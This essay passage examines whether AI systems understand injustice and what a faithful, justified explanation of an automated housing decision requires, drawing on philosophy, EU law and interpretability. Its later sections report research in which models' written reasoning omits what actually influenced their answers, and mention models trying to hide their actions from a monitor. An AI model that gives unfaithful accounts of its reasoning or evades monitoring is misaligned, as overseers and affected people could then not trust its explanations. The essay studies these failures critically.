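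Mudd could say that these models are only following other goals, which their developers chose. She contrasts a rational being with a mechanical one, which is driven by its earlier states. But a human brain is also a physical system driven by its earlier states, so if that rules out reasoning about ends, it rules it out for people too. If people can still act for reasons, then being a physical system does not disqualify a machine, and critics need to explain what else it lacks.

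Combining Hume's and Kant's views doesn't strengthen the argument that machines can't be moral agents. Hume thought that moral distinctions come from feeling, so on his view a machine without feelings has no morality of its own, however well it reasons. Kant thought that duty binds rational beings as such, so on his view a machine that could really ask whether its ends were justified might be a moral agent even without sympathy. Someone who objects that machines lack both feelings and free reason is relying on two theories, and neither treats both deficiencies as decisive.

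Mudd's argument is relevant to whether a system understands why injustice matters, if such understanding includes seeing injustice as a reason to change its own goals. In a column for Prospect, she also warns that a purely instrumental view of intelligence could weaken people's capacity to learn.

### Giving reasons and extending them

A machine might do fairly well by Alison Hills's account of moral understanding. In "Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology" (2009), she distinguishes knowing that something is wrong from understanding why. If a reliable friend tells you that an act is wrong, you can know that it is. To understand why, you also have to be able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, conclude from the reasons that the act is wrong, and do the same in similar cases.

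Suppose Sandy's landlord keeps her deposit to punish her for reporting damp. Someone who understands why this is wrong can say that the landlord is punishing Sandy for a legitimate complaint. They will see the same wrong when an employer gives a worker a bad reference for reporting a broken guard rail, but not when a landlord keeps part of a deposit to replace a window the tenant broke, even though that tenant also loses money.

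Researchers can test for these abilities, and models already show some of them in writing. One could therefore argue that models increasingly understand why injustice matters, because understanding why an act is unjust is just the ability to give the reasons and extend them, and models can increasingly do both. The argument is weakest in assuming that these abilities are enough for understanding. Hills also requires the person to believe the verdict and the reasons for it, and philosophers dispute whether models believe anything. A model might also reach its verdicts by one process and write its explanations by another, in which case the explanations would not give the reasons it used.

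None of Hills's abilities is a feeling or motive, so an amoralist could have them all. "Understands why injustice matters" can therefore mean either grasping the reasons or caring about injustice. Hills's abilities are evidence of grasping the reasons, but Smith and Zwitter think the caring is missing.

### Knowing without caring

How much the difference matters in practice depends on what people want a system to do. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, considers very advanced systems that act in situations people can't follow. He says part of philosophers' work is deciding how a concept applies outside familiar practice, for example when they ask whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. AI systems will face many such questions. They will need the ability to reason about them in ways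 that humans would endorse on reflection, and the disposition to do so when it matters.

Carlsmith expects AI systems to gain the ability to extend human ethics to new cases eventually, without special effort, so he worries more about whether they will be disposed to use it. On the traditional picture of the danger, a superintelligent system would know perfectly well how people would extend their ethics, but like the amoralist, it would not care, and it would have far more power.

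His main example is manipulation. Some cases, such as brainwashing, are obvious, but people have no settled view about others, such as emotional rhetoric. A system trying not to manipulate people could not always ask them what counts, because it might be able to predict that they would say yes to one wording of the question and no to another. Choosing the wording would then itself raise the question of manipulation, and the system would have to apply the concept without their help. Carlsmith thinks that an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty could still be honest in the cases that matter, but that subtle cases like manipulation demand a closer match to human concepts.

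Carlsmith calls this kind of philosophy "human-like" instead of "correct" because he suspects that there may be no objectively right way to extend ethical concepts, and he accepts that people may extend them differently. A commenter on his essay replied that this leaves an unattractive choice between imposing one philosophical tradition on everyone and reproducing all of them. The commenter also feared that AI systems might overtake people in most fields while remaining worse at philosophy, which would undermine Carlsmith's assumption that they will become capable at it without special effort. This fear is reasonable because, as Carlsmith says, no experiment shows that an answer in ethics was wrong, so mistakes would be hard to notice and train away.

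Even a system with both the capability and the disposition might not be a moral agent, if an agent must be able to answer for what it does. People often understand a concept without caring about it, or without being fully answerable for their conduct. A five-year-old can complain accurately that his sister's slice of cake is unfairly large, but nobody holds him fully responsible for what he does. The amoralist doesn't care about his tenants, but we still blame him. A program that picks out tenants' complaints for a housing office to investigate needs something close to the concept of injustice, but it doesn't need to be an agent, because the officials who act on its results are answerable for them. If the office let the program settle the complaints by itself, the program would also need the disposition that Carlsmith describes, and the officials would still have to answer to the tenants.

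## What must an explanation show before a machine's judgement about a person can be accepted?

Officials who are accountable to a tenant have to be able to tell her why they decided as they did. If a program made or influenced the decision, she may be asking any of three questions: which facts about her affected the result, which concept the program applied to those facts, or why that is a good reason to treat her this way.

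### Sandy's application

Suppose Sandy lives in the European Union and applies for a flat through a letting agency. The agency's program gives one point for every €50 of monthly income and one for every €200 of savings. It subtracts ten points if the applicant's last landlord ended the tenancy. Applicants need 32 points.

| Item | Sandy | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €1,950 | +39 |
| Savings | €400 | +2 |
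| Last landlord ended the tenancy | Yes | −10 |
| Total | | 31 |

The program refuses her. The formula is so simple that anyone can see from the table which inputs affected the result. The program has no internal states that could represent a concept, so the question about concepts barely applies, although whoever chose the points presumably meant them to measure how reliable a tenant would be.

The agency might instead use a language model that reads the whole application, including a letter about the eviction, and recommends refusal. Researchers can still test which inputs matter by editing the application. If the model accepts Sandy once they delete the eviction, the eviction made the difference. But models could link the same fact to different concepts. The agency's model might treat an evicted person as unreliable, while a housing charity's model might treat her as urgently in need and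 move her up the list. To find out which concept a model used, researchers have to look inside it, for instance by removing a direction from its activations and checking whether the recommendation changes.

Suppose an explanation shows that the model classed Sandy as unreliable. We would still have to ask whether this was a good reason to refuse her. Nothing in her story suggests that she missed the rent. She lost her flat because a developer bought the building, so the eviction is not evidence that she is unreliable. Landlords have a legitimate interest in getting the rent, but families have to live somewhere, so it is harder to decide whether real unreliability would justify refusing a family a home, and no measurement of the model could settle it.

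### Fifty euros

The agency might write to Sandy that €50 more income a month would have changed the result. This is true, since the extra income would have brought her to 32 points. Computer scientists call this kind of statement a counterfactual explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who proposed such explanations in 2017, wanted them to help people understand a decision, contest it and learn what to change. A company can also give such explanations without revealing its whole program.

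But several other counterfactuals are equally true. Another €200 of savings would have brought Sandy to 32 points, and she would have had that much left if she hadn't needed a car. If her last landlord had not ended the tenancy, she would have had 41 points and would have qualified even with a monthly income of €1,500. The agency's letter mentions the smallest change in income, which makes the refusal look like a narrow miss by someone who earns slightly too little. A letter about the eviction would have given her much better grounds for a complaint.

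All these explanations also treat the cut-off as fixed. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 flats, and the agency sets the cut-off so that 20 pass. If Sandy alone earned €50 more, she would get a flat and somebody else would miss out. If all 100 earned €50 more, every score would rise by one point, the agency would raise the cut-off to 33, and Sandy, now on 32, would still be refused. The explanation is true of each applicant who missed by a point, but it would not help them if they all acted on it. It leaves out the shortage of flats, which is what makes Sandy's case an injustice on Young's account.

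### What EU law requires

Two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, cover automated decisions about people. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows exceptions, for example where a contract requires an automated decision, but people can then normally ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

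In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the argument that a credit agency only calculates a score and somebody else makes the decision. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, explains that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court did not decide how much the agency must then explain.

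It did so in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian woman known as CK. A mobile phone company refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically assessed her as a poor credit risk. According to the judgment, available on the legal database BAILII, Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the phone company had relied on a different assessment.

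An expert appointed by that court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her own value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that she could check the explanation. The Court of Justice instead required Dun & Bradstreet to explain, in a form she could understand, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculations did not excuse the company from giving this explanation.

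If a company claims that its explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the individual's. The Court also found that Austria could not protect trade secrets by excluding the right of access as a general rule.

The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result, and repeated this in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The sentence about €50 gives this kind of explanation, so a court might accept it from Sandy's letting agency, although Sandy could reply that it left out the role of the eviction.

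The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, one that reports what really produced the result, but not a justification. The Court quotes official guidelines under which a company should explain the "rationale" behind a decision or the criteria it used. Even so, the agency could comply by writing that it deducts ten points for an eviction because it regards evicted tenants as a risk, without showing that this is true or fair. The explanation is mainly meant to let people contest the decision, and Sandy could then argue that her eviction should not count. Article 22 gives her this opportunity but does not define a good reason.

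EU law sometimes requires a justification in other areas. For example, if a company's neutral-looking criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, the rules on indirect discrimination require the company to show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Being poor or recently evicted does not by itself put Sandy in a protected group, though she might argue that a rule against single parents mostly affects women.

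### Article 86 and the 2026 Omnibus

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It applies when a person or organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This could help Sandy if an employee at the agency made the final choice after reading the model's recommendation.

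Whether Sandy's refusal is covered depends on what the system does. *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, a notice from the leasing industry body Leaseurope, confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. A program that estimates whether Sandy will pay the rent arguably evaluates her creditworthiness, but one that predicts whether her children will annoy the neighbours probably does not.

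The start date of Article 86 is also not entirely clear. The European Union originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for most of the Act, including Article 86. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July, postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 86. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's note, gives 2 August as the start date for provisions that the Omnibus did not postpone. On this reading, people have had the right since August.

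However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. For the systems Article 86 covers, those rules apply from 2 December 2027. A company could therefore argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Sandy's lawyer could reply that the article refers directly to an annex listing the systems, and that legislators would have named the article if they had wanted to postpone it. Both readings are reasonable, and only a court can decide between them.

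Many older systems may remain exempt even after December 2027. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. People may also not know that they have anything to ask about. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) lists a separate duty to inform people about the use of such systems, but the Omnibus postponed that part of the Act. The European Union's legislators attributed the delay mainly to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies.

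Like the GDPR, Article 86 requires an explanation of what happened. The "main elements of the decision" might include the agency's reasons, but not a demonstration that those reasons are good. The Omnibus also allows more companies to use sensitive data, such as people's ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. An agency could use such data to check whether its points system disadvantages a minority, but these checks are optional for most companies that use these systems.

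### Why people need the reason as well as the cause

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues for a stronger right in "The Right to Explanation" (2022). Her argument has roughly four steps.

1. People have an important interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to pursue their aims within an institution and hold it to account when it treats them badly.
2. This interest needs protection in hierarchical institutions that people cannot easily avoid.
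3. People can protect it only if they know which rules such an institution applies to them and what is supposed to justify those rules.
4. Institutions can provide this at a tolerable cost, so people have a right to it.

Vredenburgh therefore asks for both causal and normative explanations. The causal explanation helps Sandy prepare her next application and notice mistakes. The normative one lets her object that a rule meant to exclude unreliable tenants also excludes people whose building has been sold. Housing fits the second step well, because Sandy can avoid any one agency but has to rent from someone.

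Companies are most likely to dispute the fourth step, since an explanation could help applicants game the system and competitors copy it. The procedure in CK's case partly answers the worry about competitors. Gaming is a problem mainly where people can change a measured fact without changing what it is supposed to show. For example, applicants might borrow money for a week to inflate their savings, but they can't easily fake several years of rent payments.

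The fixed number of flats suggests another limit to causal explanations. If Sandy uses a causal explanation to raise her score, she displaces another applicant, and there would still be only 20 flats even if a hundred people were well informed. A normative explanation is more useful here because tenants can use it to challenge a bad rule together.

"The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines" (2018), by Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas, explains why describing a rule is not enough. It distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if nobody can follow how it gets from the inputs to the result. It is non-intuitive if people can follow the rule but can't see why it makes sense. Explaining the rule solves only the problem of inscrutability. Suppose an agency discloses that applicants lose three points if they apply after midnight. The rule is easy to understand,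 but the disclosure doesn't show whether it reflects a real connection with unpaid rent, an accident of the data or a prejudice against shift workers.

People usually fill this gap with intuition, which can mislead them in both directions. The midnight rule sounds arbitrary but might predict unpaid rent quite well, while a sensible-sounding rule about past evictions might mostly measure where developers have been buying. Selbst and Barocas therefore want institutions to document how they built a model and why they built it that way. For Sandy's agency, the records would have to show who chose ten points, what data supported the choice, and whether "bad tenant" meant someone who stopped paying or anyone who had ever been a week late. They should also show which causes the data left out, because an agency that never recorded why tenancies ended could not have noticed the problem with Sandy's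 eviction.

### Judging Sandy by what other people did

An essay in CCCB Lab, a Barcelona cultural centre's online magazine, imagines a judge who finds a man guilty because of his first name, age, neighbourhood and school grades. It compares this judge to a program that police in Durham, England, used to predict who would reoffend. The essay draws on the philosopher G. H. von Wright, who distinguished the causes that explain how something came about from the reasons that let us understand it in terms of human aims and values. A program finds correlations, which are not reasons to convict. According to the essay, even a program that was always right would be incompatible with our idea of justice.

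This argument is convincing for a criminal verdict, which is supposed to rest on evidence that the accused did something. A first name is not evidence of that kind, and the accused could not answer it by giving his side of the story. A prediction differs from a verdict, though. If a landlord knew for certain that an applicant would never pay rent, choosing somebody else would not obviously be unjust, because it would not be a punishment. The objection to predicting is stronger where the program is often wrong, or where a refusal does so much harm that it resembles a punishment.

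Real predictions are often wrong about individuals. Suppose 12 out of every 100 past tenants with 31 points fell behind with the rent. If the agency refuses everyone with that score, it turns away 88 people who would have paid on time for every 12 who wouldn't. Sandy can reasonably complain that the agency is judging her by what strangers did. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, discusses this complaint in "Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops" (2022). He calls the principle behind it individual justice, the idea that an institution should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones.

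Taken literally, this standard would rule out almost every judgement about the future. A landlord trusts a good reference because people with good references have usually paid. A more defensible version would require the agency to look for relevant evidence about Sandy herself, give most weight to things she did, and let her correct that evidence. Her record of paying rent would meet this version better than her postcode. Her eviction is mostly evidence about the developer, although it looks like evidence about her.

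Rasmus Berg Palm and Pola Schwöbel defend automation in The Gradient's *Justitia ex Machina* (2021). They see nothing wrong in principle with using statistics about other people. They suggest that most of us would think it fair to keep someone in prison because of a long criminal record if people with such records reoffend more often. They also insist on comparing programs with the people who would otherwise decide. In one experiment, rolling dice affected the sentences that legal experts proposed. The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in which simple statistical rules mostly predicted clinical outcomes better than professionals, and more than 200 later studies have had similar results. People are opaque too, because they may not know their own motives or may lie about them.

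Palm and Schwöbel conclude that we should build our best judgement into a model. Designers can deliberate calmly once, and the model will apply the result even when a human official would have been tired or prejudiced. This is a good argument against assuming that Sandy would do better with a letting agent. An agent who disliked single mothers could refuse her and invent a reason, and she might never find out.

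But the argument depends on the designers thinking of everything relevant. If they forgot that landlords sometimes evict people who have done nothing wrong, the program repeats the mistake with every applicant, whereas some human agents would have read Sandy's letter and made an exception. Mistakes can also reinforce themselves. Palm and Schwöbel give the example of predictive policing, where officers sent to an area in greater numbers discover more crime there, which seems to confirm the prediction. Similarly, an applicant who becomes homeless after several refusals will look like a worse risk next time.

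A justification does not have to report someone's motives accurately, so the comparison with human opacity is less damaging than it first appears. Suppose a judge's lunch influenced her decision, but she also wrote an opinion with sound legal arguments for it. An appeal court can check those arguments without knowing about the lunch. The imaginary judge in Barcelona, by contrast, reports his motives honestly but has no justification. A decision can therefore have a faithful explanation without a good justification, or the reverse. Sandy needs both, because if the written reasons played no part in the decision, they don't show how the agency will treat the next applicant, and she can't tell whether prejudice affected the outcome.

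### Consistency or empathy

In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, the sociologist Schenk (2025) asked what makes people more willing to accept an AI judge. Schenk surveyed 793 students at two Swiss universities between 2021 and 2023. They read about an AI that decides by itself whether to convict someone of an assault that caused minor injuries. The descriptions varied in whether the AI always reaches the same decision when the events are the same, and whether it can empathise with the accused and the victim in a way that influences its decision. Most students rated all four combinations, which gave 3,007 ratings on a five-point scale of how acceptable it was to let the AI decide.

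Consistency raised acceptance by 0.26 points, and empathy raised it by 0.45. Empathy's effect was nearly twice as large among students who cared strongly about their relations with others as among those who cared relatively little. The students who cared strongly were also less willing to accept an AI judge in general.

The students therefore wanted some of what Palm and Schwöbel offer, but more of what the defenders of individual justice want. Schenk sees the two ideals as in tension, and in practice they often are, but a judge can satisfy both by always giving the same hardship the same weight. GPT-4o's simulated appeal rulings followed precedent and ignored sympathy, so they would have satisfied only the preference for consistency.

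The survey measures what people find acceptable, not what would justify a decision. Students are not typical of the public, and Schenk told them that the AI had empathy, which nobody can assume about a real system. The two features and the background variables accounted for only 6% of the variation in ratings, so most of the disagreement about AI judges had other sources. A company might also respond to such results by making its refusals sound kinder. A warm letter explaining that €50 more income would have changed the result would still leave out the eviction and the shortage of flats.

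### Can a model write its own explanation?

A letting agency that uses a language model could ask it to write the explanation, and the model would produce a clear, polite letter in seconds. The Court's standard would require the letter to describe the principles "actually applied", and research from 2025 gives reasons to doubt that the letter would do so.

In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the reasoning that models write out before answering reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. If the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful account of the reasoning should mention it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

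In "Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful" (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both and gave plausible reasons each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering.

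The studies measure different failures, so their results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet need not contradict each other. Arcuschin and colleagues counted cases in which a model's answers visibly conflicted, while Chen and colleagues counted influences the model left out. A letting agency should worry more about omissions, because a model could give coherent reasons about income in every letter and never mention that it also recommends refusal more often when an applicant has children.

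Written reasoning is more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding what they were doing from a monitor when the task was too hard to solve without writing out the steps. This is less reassuring for housing applications, because a model can probably recommend refusal without writing out any reasoning.

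All these models are out of date, and newer ones may report their reasoning better or worse. In Ferrara's 2026 experiments, models rarely reported a pain-like state he had induced, but the smaller ones did so more often after he trained them to. This suggests that training can help, although the experiments concerned short reports rather than full reasoning. A company that trained its model to write better explanations would still have to check that they had become more accurate and not just more convincing.

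The agency could check the letter the way researchers can check a model's moral reasons, by changing the fact given as the reason for the refusal. If the model still refuses Sandy after a tester doubles her income, low income can't be the whole explanation. The tester can then remove the children, the eviction and her first name, one at a time.

### An internal direction as evidence in an appeal

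Palm and Schwöbel describe two tools for examining a model. LIME makes many slightly altered copies of an input, records the model's outputs and fits a simple formula to them. In Sandy's case, this might show that the eviction counted about as much as €500 of monthly income. The formula is only an approximation, and it may fail for applicants who are very different from her. The second tool, developed by Been Kim and colleagues, finds a direction for a concept and tests how that direction affects the result. Palm and Schwöbel suggest that if strengthening a direction for being Black raises a person's predicted risk of reoffending, the model uses race.

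Adding a direction to a model shows that the model would respond to it, but not that the direction influenced a particular decision. To show that, an expert has to remove the direction in that case and see whether the decision changes.

Suppose Sandy appeals, and an expert builds a direction by comparing applications from parents with similar ones from people without children. The model recommended refusing Sandy in 90 of 100 runs. When the expert removes the direction, it recommends refusal in 20. When the expert instead removes random directions of the same length, it still recommends refusal in about 88. This would be strong evidence that the recommendation depended on something the direction carries.

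The agency's lawyer could still dispute what the direction represents. Parents need larger flats and have less money to spare, so it might represent the cost of a family instead of a dislike of children. The expert could test this by removing the direction while the model judges applications from wealthy parents and from poor people without children. If this helped only the poor applicants, the lawyer would probably be right. The panel should also ask whether the result holds for directions built from other examples, because Reblitz-Richardson's directions for the same moral foundation agreed so little with each other.

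If the evidence survived all this, it would establish that the model counted Sandy's children against her, even if every letter the agency sent had mentioned only income. No one could have learned that from the letters or the agency's staff. Sandy could not do the tests herself, because she has no access to the model. The procedure in CK's case suggests that the agency could instead give the protected information to the court, and an expert could examine it without making it public.

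Such evidence is more useful for discrediting a decision than for defending one. If it shows that a model refused Sandy because of a characteristic that nobody should consider, the panel has a good reason to set the refusal aside. But if the agency showed that a direction for fairness was active throughout and that the recommendation depended on it, the panel would learn only that the model used something associated with fairness in its training examples. The refusal could still be unfair, as could one from a letting agent who sincerely said he had thought hard about fairness.

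The panel therefore has to judge the reason itself, using facts about both housing and the model. It could decide that nobody should lose ten points for an eviction caused by a developer, which would give Sandy 41 points and a flat. The twentieth applicant on the old list might then lose her flat, perhaps with no bad rule to complain about. Even if the agency could explain and justify every decision, 80 people would still have to look elsewhere. Only the people who decide what the city builds can explain why there are 20 flats for 100 applicants, or say whether that is justified.
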